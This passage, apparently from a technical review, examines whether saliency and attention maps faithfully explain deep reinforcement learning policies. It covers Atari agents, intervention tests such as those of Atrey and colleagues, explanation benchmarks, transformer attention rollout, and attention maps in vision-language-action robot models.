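Nikulin and colleagues also compared their maps with recordings of where people looked while playing, and none of the five designs was best overall. One of their three measures, normalised scanpath saliency, rescales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. A score of 0 is no better than chance. The free-lunch module had the best score in Enduro, 1.59, but the worst in Breakout, 0.51. The Dense version had the best score in Breakout, 1.39, but scored below chance in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders.

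Even a perfect match between an attention map and human gaze would not show that the map is faithful to the policy. People playing Pong watch the ball, so a map that marked the ball would score well even if the policy relied on the opponent's paddle.

In *Learning to Explain*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 30 participants which object each of the four maps of Mott and colleagues focused on in Pong, Space Invaders and BattleZone. The participants did not reach a majority on any map. In Pong, between 32% and 43% found a given map meaningless or hard to interpret, and at most 29% named the ball. With the blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues, 89% named the ball. Participants could choose only visible objects, such as the player, the ball and the score, so they could not choose an empty spot on the ball's path. The study therefore shows that the maps are hard to read, but it does not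 show that they are wrong.

Ji and colleagues proposed training the agent to attend to what people consider important. In their method, Concept-PPO, people first mark the important objects in some frames, and a separate network learns to predict these marks. Reinforcement learning then minimizes the loss L = L_rl + ψL_expl, where L_rl is the usual training loss, L_expl measures how far the agent's attention departs from the predicted marks, and ψ sets the strength of this penalty. In each game, more than 70% of the participants preferred the resulting explanations. The agent also scored higher than an ordinary one in five of six Atari games and about the same in Pong. But the penalty changes the policy as well as its attention maps, and somebody has to know in advance which objects matter.

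### Separate maps for the policy, the value and each action

A single attention map shared by the actor and the critic can't show which regions each relies on. In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) gave each its own map. Their agent, Mask-Attention A3C, computes a shared grid of features and sends it to a policy branch and a value branch. Each branch uses a sigmoid to calculate a mask M, which gives every location a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies its features F by the mask: F′ = F · M. Unlike softmax weights, mask values don't have to sum to 1, so a mask can highlight the entire screen. The value mask did this at the start of Ms. Pac-Man, and the highlighted area shrank as the player ate the dots.

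Itaya and colleagues report scores on six Atari games. They trained each design five times and show only the best run. The clearest gain was in Seaquest, where the agent with both masks averaged 6,702 points, against 2,728 for the same agent without masks. The agent with both masks was also the only design that learned to surface for oxygen. In Breakout, it scored slightly lower than the agent without masks.

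To test the policy mask, the researchers replaced M with 1 − M during play, which suppresses the marked areas and lets the rest through. Average scores fell by more than 90% in every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent's score dropped from 5,314 points to 194, below the 248 scored by random play. This does not prove that the agent relied on the marked areas, because the later layers had never received features weighted in this way and might have failed with any badly distorted mask. Testing a randomly shuffled mask as well would have helped to separate the two explanations.

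In another test, the researchers painted a full oxygen gauge onto the Seaquest image while the submarine was rising to refill. The submarine rose for two more frames and then dived. The policy mask stopped marking the gauge immediately, while the value mask began to cover the whole gauge only as the submarine dived. Separate maps are useful here because a combined map would have hidden this difference in timing.

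Both masks leave open why the agent chose one action over another. Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Action Q-Transformer*, designed a network that produces a separate map for each candidate action:

1. Convolutional layers reduce the frame to a grid of 7 by 7 locations.
2. An encoder uses self-attention, in which each location's features become a weighted mix of the features at all locations. The network computes the state's value V from the result.
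3. A decoder has one query for each action. The query starts as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the action's place, and a learned layer turns it into a vector. Its attention weights over the 49 locations form the map for that action.
4. The decoder's output gives the action's advantage, Adv(a). The network combines it with V to estimate the action's value: Q(a) = V + Adv(a) − (the average advantage over all actions).

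In one Breakout frame, the attention map for "right" highlighted the area to the right of the paddle, and the map for "left" highlighted the area to its left. As the ball approached, all the maps highlighted the paddle, more strongly for actions with higher estimated values. Having a map for each action comes closer than a single map to explaining why the agent chose one action over another. But Itaya and colleagues illustrated the maps with a few frames they had selected, and did not test them by editing the image or the weights.

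The researchers trained the attention agent on 17 Atari games and compared it with Rainbow, a DQN with several improvements. The attention agent scored higher in some games, including Bowling and Breakout, and lower in others, including Seaquest and Fishing Derby. To raise the low scores, they trained a new version to imitate the Q-values of a fully trained Rainbow agent, gradually phasing out the imitation over the first half of training. The new version beat Rainbow in Seaquest and Fishing Derby but did worse than the original version in Bowling and Breakout. In some games, researchers may therefore need to train an opaque agent first to get one that plays well and has readable attention maps.

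The design also builds its queries from a list of actions, so it can't be used for continuous control. In 2023 the researchers left the analysis of more complex tasks, such as robot control and autonomous driving, to future work. The masks in Mask-Attention A3C don't need such a list, and Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2024) applied a later version of the method to a robot manipulation task as well as Atari. Masks in the sigmoid design can mark regions that don't affect the decision, so the later version adds a loss that discourages this.

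### How much of the image one location covers

Attention maps often look more precise than they are. In the Action Q-Transformer, each location in the first convolutional layer covers 8 by 8 pixels of the image. This grows to 20 by 20 in the second layer and 36 by 36 in the third, so each location on the final grid can respond to about 18% of an 84 by 84 image. In Pong, a patch of that size can contain both the ball and a paddle. A bright spot there would not show whether the policy follows the ball or the opponent.

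The self-attention in the encoder makes this worse because it mixes features from the whole frame before the decoder computes its weights. In deep transformers, the same problem occurs at every layer. In Mott and colleagues' agent, a location also covers 36 by 36 pixels of the current frame, which is only about 4% of it. But the recurrent layer before the attention passes information between neighbouring locations at every step, so over several frames a value can pick up information from much further away. A weight of zero still blocks the value at that location, but the same information may reach the LSTM through a neighbour.

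Nikulin and colleagues tried moving the attention closer to the pixels by placing their module after the first convolutional layer, where each location covers a small patch. The scores hardly changed, but the maps became less coherent. A stricter design applies attention to the raw image before any other layer. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2020 agent that selects a fixed number of image patches and discards the others. A discarded patch cannot affect the features computed for its neighbours, so the map's boundaries accurately show which parts of the image the agent could use.

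### The cost of retraining

These designs explain only agents that contain them, as Shi, Huang and colleagues point out in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The owner of an already trained Atari agent or robot controller would have to redesign and retrain its network to get an attention map.

The redesigned agent may then play differently from the original. In Mott and colleagues' comparison on Ms. Pac-Man, the feedforward baseline's value estimate depended mostly on the score display, while the attention agent's depended on the paths ahead of the player. In Seaquest, Mask-Attention A3C surfaced for oxygen, but the agent without masks did not. In both cases, an attention map from the redesigned agent would have misrepresented the original.

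Shi and colleagues avoid retraining by placing a second network in front of a frozen policy. This network learns a mask that keeps as little of the image as possible while leaving the policy's action almost unchanged. The mask is a saliency map, although they call it an attention mask, because the policy did not compute it. The method resembles VisionMask and shares its main weakness, which is that a mask can reproduce an action without showing what the policy used. Its advantage is breadth, as they used it with three training algorithms on Atari games and a driving simulator. All of their agents had real-valued actions.

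In *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch*, Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues (2022) added attention to a robot policy that was already trained. They first trained a DQN in simulation to steer a robot around furniture by moving forward, turning left or turning right. They then froze the DQN and attached a branch to its convolutional layers. The branch learned to predict the DQN's choice of action, producing an attention map as part of each prediction. On average, the maps highlighted the left of the image for left turns and the right for right turns. Deleting the most strongly highlighted areas reduced the accuracy of the branch's predictions faster than deleting random areas did.

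By design, attaching the branch leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, but this also means that the DQN does not use the map. The branch shares the DQN's early layers and then computes its prediction separately, so it could reach the same action using different parts of the image than the DQN does. The deletion test of Maruyama and colleagues does not rule this out, because it measured the branch's predictions.

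## Do saliency and attention maps hold up when they are tested?

Researchers have mostly interpreted saliency and attention maps by watching an agent play with the map laid over the screen. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) checked how often these interpretations had been tested. From a pool of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims, made in 11 of the papers, that used such maps as evidence about an agent. All 46 claims treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 came with further evidence. For one of these, researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes added a pellet right beside a route it had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it.

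The untested claims include the "kill shot" in Pong and the "trip wires" of Mott and colleagues. Some claims were too vague to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, with no prediction of what the agent would have done differently if it had understood.

### A template for claims that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every such claim in the same form:

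{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

X is something a person can point to on the screen, such as the bricks in Breakout. R is what the network has supposedly learned about it, and B is what the agent should therefore do. Changing the game then gives the claim a chance to fail. The researchers distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion changes the pixels but not the state of the game. Blurring a patch of the screen is a distortion.
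- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state of the game, and therefore the pixels, but keeps the concept in question. Mirroring the bricks in Breakout moves a tunnel to the other side, but it is still a tunnel.
- A "fat-hand" intervention changes the concept as well. Moving the player to a new position, for example, alters its distance from every enemy at once, so it is hard to say which change made the difference.

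The semantics-preserving kind is the most useful for testing a claim. If an agent has learned to recognise tunnels in general, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is.

Atrey and colleagues made such changes with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. They trained agents with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and made Jacobian, blur and object saliency maps. Object maps are made by hiding one whole object at a time.

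### Three case studies

Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel that a Breakout agent digs through the bricks, and a popular interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained the difference. They then moved the ball and paddle to the left as well, but the original saliency pattern did not return. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location, and that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

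This is evidence against the interpretation, but it does not show whether the map is accurate. If the policy treats a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right, an accurate map should change when the tunnel moves.

The next two studies used Amidar, in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player. Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always produce the same score, and an agent could use the score to tell how far along a memorised route it was. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways:

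- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

The researchers averaged the results over 50 samples of 1,000 steps. Every change affected the agent's reward, typically because the player died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual course. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variance (0.274² ≈ 0.075). In the main text, the researchers call all but one of these correlations insignificant, but their appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The relationship is therefore weak, but probably not zero. Some of it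 may arise because, after an early death, the researchers set the saliency to zero and held the reward constant.

The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the displayed score, since changing the score changed how well it played. But they did not show how the agent used the score or how much a particular change would harm its play.

The third study tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency on the object maps ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 for the five enemies. A negative value means that the enemy was more salient when it was closer. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was significant.

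The blur maps gave a slightly different result. In ordinary play, all five correlations were negative, from −0.191 to −0.320, with very small p-values. When the researchers moved the enemies, only the correlation for the enemy with the most data was still significant, at −0.126. These numbers fit a weak effect better than the lack of correlation that Atrey and colleagues describe. A linear correlation could also miss an agent that reacts only when an enemy is a few steps away.

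### How far the criticism reaches

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool. Researchers can use them to form a hypothesis, but must then test it by changing the game. Some later research does this by pairing saliency maps with tests of behaviour.

The experiments are too narrow to show how often saliency maps mislead people. They cover two deterministic games, one training algorithm and feedforward networks, which have no memory beyond the frames they receive. The researchers expected repeated interventions to work poorly on recurrent agents, whose memory still contains what happened before each change. They did not test attention maps, although nine of the claims in their survey relied on them.

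Another objection, from Huber and colleagues, is that when a hypothesis fails, these experiments cannot show whether the map misrepresented the agent or a person misread an accurate map. People must also think up and check each hypothesis, which makes the method hard to use for comparing many kinds of map.

### Frames the game could never produce

A game draws each frame from its internal state, which includes the position of every object. The network then turns the frame into an action. Saliency methods alter the frame between these two steps. When a researcher blurs the ball in Pong, the ball still has an exact position in the game's state, but the frame contains a smudge that the game would never draw.

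The network learned only from frames that the game can draw, so its training doesn't determine how it should respond to altered frames. If its output changes, it may have lost information it relies on, or it may be reacting to an unfamiliar image. The saliency score does not distinguish between these causes. In an extreme case, some of the DQNs that Huber and colleagues tested assigned a higher value to a completely obscured frame than to the original, even though hiding the game could not have improved the agent's prospects.

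Changing the game's state avoids this problem because the game then draws a proper frame, but that frame may still be unfamiliar to the agent. An agent that always tunnels through one side of the Breakout wall may never have seen a tunnel on the other side, so Atrey and colleagues' own tests could have a milder version of the same problem.

### Reconstructing the action from the map

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a test that does not depend on anyone's interpretation of a map. If a map captures the reasons for an action, a fixed procedure should be able to recover the action from it. Their procedure has four steps:

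1. For each object i in the frame and each action a, compute an attribution g_i(a), which says how strongly the object supports that action.
2. Label each object with the action it supports most: G_i = argmax_a g_i(a).
3. Let all objects within a distance λ of the player vote for their labels. The action with the most votes is the reconstruction.
4. Compare the reconstruction with the action the agent prefers. The agreement score is the share of frames in which they match.

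Suppose five pellets lie near Pac-Man, three labelled "west" and two "north". The reconstruction is the majority label, "west", and the frame counts as a match if the agent goes west. In another version, every object's label counts, with a weight of exp(−r²) at distance r. A pellet one step away has a weight of 0.37, and a pellet two steps away has a weight of 0.02.

Chen and colleagues limited the votes by distance because some maps gave high scores to food far from the player. When they removed objects at different distances from Pac-Man, removing distant ones rarely changed the agent's action. They chose the distance measure themselves, and it differs between games. In Breakout, it is the number of bricks between a given brick and the player.

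The table shows the agreement scores for the version with a distance limit, using the best limit for each method. Occlusion and SARFA are perturbation methods, and occlusion replaces one object at a time with zeros. The other three methods use gradients. The smoothed version averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients average it along a path from a blank input to the real one.

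| Agent | Occlusion | SARFA | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grid of objects | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, image | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, image, with attention | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Space Invaders, image | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Breakout, image | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

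Chen and colleagues concluded that perturbation methods are significantly better suited to explaining these agents. The evidence is strong only for the first row, where the agent has four possible actions and the gradient methods score barely above the 25% expected from guessing. In the image games, the differences are small, and in Space Invaders the plain gradient ranked first. The agent in the first row receives a grid of ones and zeros that marks where each object is. Replacing a pellet's 1 with a 0 gives an input that also occurs in the game, after Pac-Man has eaten the pellet. This may be why occlusion worked so much better for that agent.

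Chen and colleagues also compared their method with attention weights, using an agent that Annasamy and Sycara had designed with built-in attention. The new reconstructions matched this agent's actions more often than those Annasamy and Sycara had made from its attention weights. But the comparison covered one agent in one game, and the best new score was only 0.33.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of fidelity. If most of the food lies to the west, a map that highlights food could recover "west" even if the agent went that way to escape a ghost. A policy might also react to a combination of objects, such as a ghost next to a pellet. A vote among separate objects cannot represent that combination, so an accurate map could get a low score.

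### Randomised networks and random maps

Even an untrained convolutional network responds to edges and bright spots, so its saliency map may highlight the ball in a video game and look convincing. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues, working with image classifiers, therefore proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers to see whether its saliency maps change.

Huber and colleagues applied this check to five perturbation methods on DQNs for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. The methods were occlusion, SARFA, Greydanus and colleagues' blur method, RISE and LIME. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and averages the results. LIME divides the image into patches, removes different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the network's responses. The researchers randomised one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and used three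 measures to compare the new maps with the originals over 1,000 frames per game.

Occlusion, SARFA and RISE passed the check, which tests whether a map depends on the learned weights. The blur method depended too little on the output layer because its score counts changes in all actions. LIME's maps stayed very similar on the measure that compares edges, but this is probably harmless. LIME divides a given frame into the same patches every time, so the edges between patches stay in place even when the scores change. Passing does not prove that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the learned weights and still rank the pixels wrongly.

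For this reason, the researchers also ran the test that uncovers a hidden frame pixel by pixel, starting with the pixels a map ranks highest. They first tried 4,918 combinations of settings to give each method a fair chance, then included randomly generated maps for comparison. In two games, when the frame was hidden with noise, the random maps identified the pixels behind the agent's choice of action better than any of the five methods did. They scored 0.40 in Frostbite, compared with 0.38 for the best method, and 0.89 in Space Invaders, compared with 0.87. These margins are tiny compared with the variation between frames, but a useful map should clearly beat a random one.

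SARFA beat the random maps in both Frostbite (0.73) and Space Invaders (1.02) once the researchers made its maps with blur instead of black circles. But the reversal seen in Ms. Pac-Man appeared in all four games. When the test covered the frame with black, the new SARFA maps scored lower than the old ones. The researchers concluded that none of the methods shows in general which region mattered most to a decision. Each shows something narrower, such as how the presence of an object affected the choice of action, and only if the way of hiding pixels suits the game.

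### Benchmarks of explanation methods

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides trained agents for six games so that researchers can compare many explanation methods on the same agents. It measures what happens when the inputs that a method ranks highest or lowest are hidden or slightly disturbed. It also measures stability, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes a little.

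In the two image games, Breakout and Pong, gradient methods generally scored better than perturbation methods, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' conclusion. In one test, the researchers hid the pixels that each method ranked as unimportant and checked how often the agent still chose the same action. In Breakout, the average score over different numbers of hidden pixels was 0.65 for integrated gradients, 0.39 for the blur method and 0.27 for SARFA. In Pong, all the methods scored between 0.15 and 0.17.

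The design of the benchmark may explain part of the difference. Two of its four fidelity measures add a small amount of noise to the input, which may favor gradient methods because a gradient describes how the output responds to small changes. Some methods also produce negative scores, so Xiong and colleagues ranked the inputs both with and without the minus signs and kept the better result. The gradient methods were therefore judged on the better of two rankings, while SARFA and the blur method, whose scores are never negative, had only one.

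Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 participants a frame with an explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. With SARFA maps, participants were right 22.5% of the time, no better than the 25% expected from guessing. For each goal, the most common answer was wrong. With videos of the agent in similar situations during training, participants were right 53.0% of the time.

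This was a hard test for a saliency map, because it explains a single action and does not show the agent's long-term goal. But the participants did not notice how little the explanations helped. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. This casts doubt on studies that only ask people whether they find a map helpful.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) evaluate written explanations of policies. Their benchmark uses Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, and three policies with different preferences, such as one that avoids attacking monsters. A language model writes the explanations, using tools that include feature attribution. Another language model then derives five predictions from each explanation, such as "without iron nearby, the agent would do something else".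 The researchers edit the game to match the conditions in each prediction, run the policy and count how many predictions come true.

A language model that wrote explanations without a set procedure scored 0.14, although its text scored 0.99 for fluency. The best existing approach, a dashboard of explanation tools, scored 0.20. Kim and colleagues' own system scored 0.46. It tests each claim in a draft by editing the game and running the policy, then removes the claims that fail. When the researchers had the model only reflect on its draft instead of running these tests, the score fell to 0.18. However, the system has an advantage because it checks its claims in much the same way as the benchmark does.

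Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to judge an explanation by whether it helps someone repair a faulty agent. They plan to damage agents on purpose, for example by making a temperature sensor read 5°C too high, and to give a language model that writes code one explanation method and the task of fixing the agent. The score is

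(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)

where P is the agent's performance. If a healthy agent earns 100 points, the broken one 20 and the repaired one 80, the score is 0.75. The researchers then subtract the score that the same language model achieves without any explanation. They expect at least one method to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a symptom that is real but is not the cause. Their paper describes the design and has no results yet.

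| Benchmark | Environments | Actions | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Breakout, Pong, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird, a basketball game | Discrete | The agent's output after changes to its input |
| Towers and colleagues | Ms. Pac-Man | Discrete | The reward used in training |
| Kim and colleagues | Crafter | Discrete | The policy's action after changes to the game |
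| Rachum and colleagues (planned) | A small treasure hunt, datacentre cooling, traffic lights | Continuous for cooling, otherwise discrete | The performance of the repaired agent |

The three benchmarks with results contain only games with discrete actions. The planned cooling task would add continuous actions, but none of the four includes a robot.

### Why fidelity scores have no ground truth

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth for an explanation: what matters in the world and what influences the model. In Pong, the ball matters in the world, and anyone who knows the game can mark it, but the opponent's paddle may be what influences the model. Fidelity concerns the influence on the model, which nobody can mark by looking at the screen and which a saliency map is meant to reveal.

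Researchers therefore estimate fidelity by hiding pixels and measuring the effect. But perturbation methods make their maps the same way, so the test and the map can share the same errors. The choice of replacement value also matters for inputs other than images. Xiong and colleagues hide a number by setting it to zero. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an angle of zero means the pole is upright, so this gives the agent false information instead of removing information.

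For image classifiers, researchers can build data in which they are almost certain what part of the image the network relies on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a dataset of circles, squares and triangles pasted onto crowded backgrounds, where one can reasonably assume that a network trained to name the shape relies on the shape. Huber and colleagues doubt that this approach carries over to reinforcement learning, because there is no fixed dataset to edit and it is unclear how an agent that plans for long-term reward should respond to an artificial object. The hint pixels of Greydanus and colleagues are the closest equivalent, but those agents learned to predict an expert's actions, which made their task similar to classification.

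A surrogate policy is easier to check than a saliency or attention map because it predicts actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines fidelity as the share of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action, so anyone can measure it by running both. Even a perfect score would not show that the two policies use the same information, since one could follow the ball and the other the opponent's paddle.

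Even with complete knowledge of the network, a researcher has to choose a definition of importance before calling a score right or wrong. For example, if a Pong policy can use either the ball or the opponent's paddle, a method that hides one object at a time may give both a score of zero, while a method that hides them together rates the pair as essential. Both results correctly describe the policy because they measure different things.

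## What goes wrong when the architecture changes?

In Mott and colleagues' agent, all the information the policy gets from the current frame passes through a single attention step. Many newer policies are transformers, which apply attention in every layer. They compute far more attention weights, but no single set of weights determines what information can affect the action.

### Attention in every layer

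A transformer divides its input into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. A token may stand for a patch of an image, a word or a past observation. Each layer updates every token in two steps:

1. The layer applies attention as in Mott and colleagues' agent, except that each token has its own query and collects values from all the tokens it can see. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and the layer combines their results.
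2. A small feedforward network transforms each token separately.

After each step, a residual connection adds the result to the token's previous content. This design makes attention weights harder to interpret for four reasons:

- There are many layers. A patch with no weight in the last layer may have passed its information to another token in the first.
- There are many heads. If one head looks only at the ball and another only at the paddle, their average is half and half. Two heads that each spread their weight evenly have the same average.
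- Residual connections carry information around the attention step. The token that produces the action keeps what it gathered in earlier layers, whatever the current weights are.
- Tokens become mixtures, as in the encoder of the Action Q-Transformer. A weight on the token at the ball's position is then no longer a weight on the ball.

### A two-token example

Suppose a network without residual connections has one attention head per layer and two tokens, one for the ball and one for the paddle, and its values pass through unchanged. The first layer mixes the tokens equally, so both become half ball and half paddle. The last layer gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, but this split makes no difference because the tokens are now identical. The ball and the paddle each contribute 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the output. A map of the last layer's weights would still make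 the ball look nine times as important as the paddle.

Attention rollout extends this calculation to a whole transformer. Abnar and Zuidema proposed it for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix of weights W, allows for the residual connection by mixing in the identity matrix I, and multiplies the layers together:

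A = ½W + ½I, R = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁

Each row of R gives the estimated share of every input token in one output token. If the two-token network had residual connections and produced its output from the first token, the last layer's weights would become 0.95 and 0.05. In the first layer, each token would have a weight of 0.75 on itself and 0.25 on the other. The ball's share would be 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725, and the paddle's 0.275.

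Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed with gradients and word-removal tests better than raw attention weights did. But it is still an approximation. It assumes an equal split between W and I, although the residual connection's real share depends on the size of the numbers it carries. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feedforward networks. If the ball's value vector is close to zero, an attention weight of 0.9 on the ball passes on almost nothing. Because every share is positive, rollout cannot show that a patch counted against an action. And if a policy computes all its logits from the same token, every action gets the same map, so the map cannot explain why the agent moved left instead of right.

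### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers in language processing had already argued about this for networks with only one attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks that classified texts and answered questions. They found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing a word. They also kept the rest of the trained network fixed and often found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that the original weights therefore could not be the reason for the prediction.

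Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They argued that a trained network computes its attention weights jointly with its other parts, so replacing the weights for one input at a time is weak evidence of what a real network could have learned. They instead trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, which proved harder than replacing weights one input at a time. When they retrained networks with equal weights on every word, accuracy barely fell on some datasets, so attention had little to explain there. They also pointed out that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation must be the only faithful account or may be one of several plausible accounts.

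For policies, the equal-weights test is the more useful of these ideas because it shows whether the attention weights affect the score before anyone interprets them. The closest test in Atari is the fixed-query version of Mott and colleagues' agent, which scored lower in most games. The search for alternative weights needs a stricter standard in a policy than in a classifier, because a slightly different action changes the next observation and small differences can add up over hundreds of steps. Researchers would therefore have to compare whole episodes. If a policy can use either of two cues, two different attention maps might both be accurate.

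### Attention over past observations

Attention can also range over time. Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the recurrent memory of a DQN with a transformer. Their agent, DTQN, is meant for tasks in which a single observation does not show everything the agent needs. It chooses an action in four steps:

1. It takes the last k observations and turns each into one token.
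2. It adds learned numbers to each token that encode its place in the sequence.
3. It passes the tokens through several transformer layers. A mask stops each token from attending to later ones.
4. It computes Q-values from every token, and acts on those from the most recent one.

DTQN trains on the Q-values from all k tokens, so it also learns to estimate rewards when it has seen only the start of a sequence. It learned faster than a recurrent DQN and reached higher success rates on nearly all the tasks. DTQN's queries, keys and values all come from the history, whereas Mott and colleagues' agent attends only to the current frame.

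DTQN's memory consists of the agent's last k observations, so a person can inspect it. A researcher can replace a single past observation and see whether the action changes, whereas Greydanus and colleagues could only disturb a recurrent memory as a whole. Anything older than k steps cannot affect the action, which no recurrent network guarantees.

Within those k steps, however, the attention weights have the same problem as in the two-token example. In HeavenHell, one of the tasks Esslinger and colleagues discuss, a priest tells the agent which way to go at a fork. The first layer can copy the priest's message into every later token, and the second layer can then read it from any of them. A small weight at the fork on the step when the agent met the priest would therefore not show that the agent had forgotten the message. Esslinger and colleagues say their pictures of attention weights show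 that DTQN "learns an understanding of the domains", but changing the priest's message in the stored history would test this more directly.

### Vision-language-action models

The largest policies in robotics are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, and train it further to control a robot.

Researchers train many VLAs only by imitation. *LaST-R1* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as raising log π(a | s), the log-probability of the action a that a human demonstrator took in situation s. Some VLAs, including LaST-R1, SimpleVLA-RL and VLA-RL, then go through reinforcement learning, which raises the expected discounted reward, as it does for an Atari agent. LaST-R1 learned from one demonstration per task and then by trial and error in LIBERO, a simulated test with a robot arm, and its average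 success rate rose from 63.9% to 99.9%. With either kind of training, the VLA is a policy because it maps observations to actions. A VLA trained only by imitation may have no value estimate to explain, but Chen and colleagues added one for the reinforcement learning stage.

VLAs also differ in how they produce actions. OpenVLA generates an action one token at a time, as a language model generates text. π0.5 has a separate part, the action expert, which refines random numbers into a short sequence of movements over several denoising steps.

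### Different recipes for an attention map

A VLA has attention weights for every layer, head and pair of tokens, and they change with every denoising step. To draw one heatmap, researchers have to choose among these weights or combine them, and papers from 2026 do this in different ways.

*World-to-Wrist* (Pan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) computes its attention map from only the final layer of the language model. It averages that layer's attention weights over all heads and over 16 extra tokens, which the model uses to predict what the wrist camera will see next. The map therefore shows where these tokens attend, and the action module takes the tokens as input along with other information.

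*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages attention over heads, layers, ten denoising steps and 16 action queries, or 160 maps for every head in every layer. It then subtracts the policy's average map over 100 reference frames and keeps only the positive values. If a policy always gives the gripper five times the average weight, the gripper disappears from the map. A patch whose weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 of the average shows up on the map, although it still receives much less weight than the gripper. The last step raises the scaled values to the power of 0.6, so a patch with a tenth of the full value appears at about a quarter of full brightness.

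Chen and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to the attention from action tokens to image tokens. Grad-CAM weights a network's internal activity by the gradient of an output, so the result, which they call attention, is partly a saliency map.

| Work | Attention from | How the map combines the weights | A bright patch has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 16 extra tokens | Final layer, averaged over heads | A large weight in the final layer |
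| Yu and colleagues | 16 action queries | Averaged over heads, layers and denoising steps, minus the usual map | More weight than usual for this policy |
| Chen and colleagues | Action tokens | Grad-CAM | Attention that a gradient links to the output |

The same network can produce different saliency maps depending on how they are computed. Suppose the action token gives patches A and B weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the first of two layers, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the last. A map from the final layer alone highlights B, while a map averaged over both layers weights the patches equally. If B's content has no influence on the action, a gradient method should not highlight B. So if a published map of one VLA highlights the gripper and a map of another highlights the target object, the difference may come entirely from how the maps were computed.

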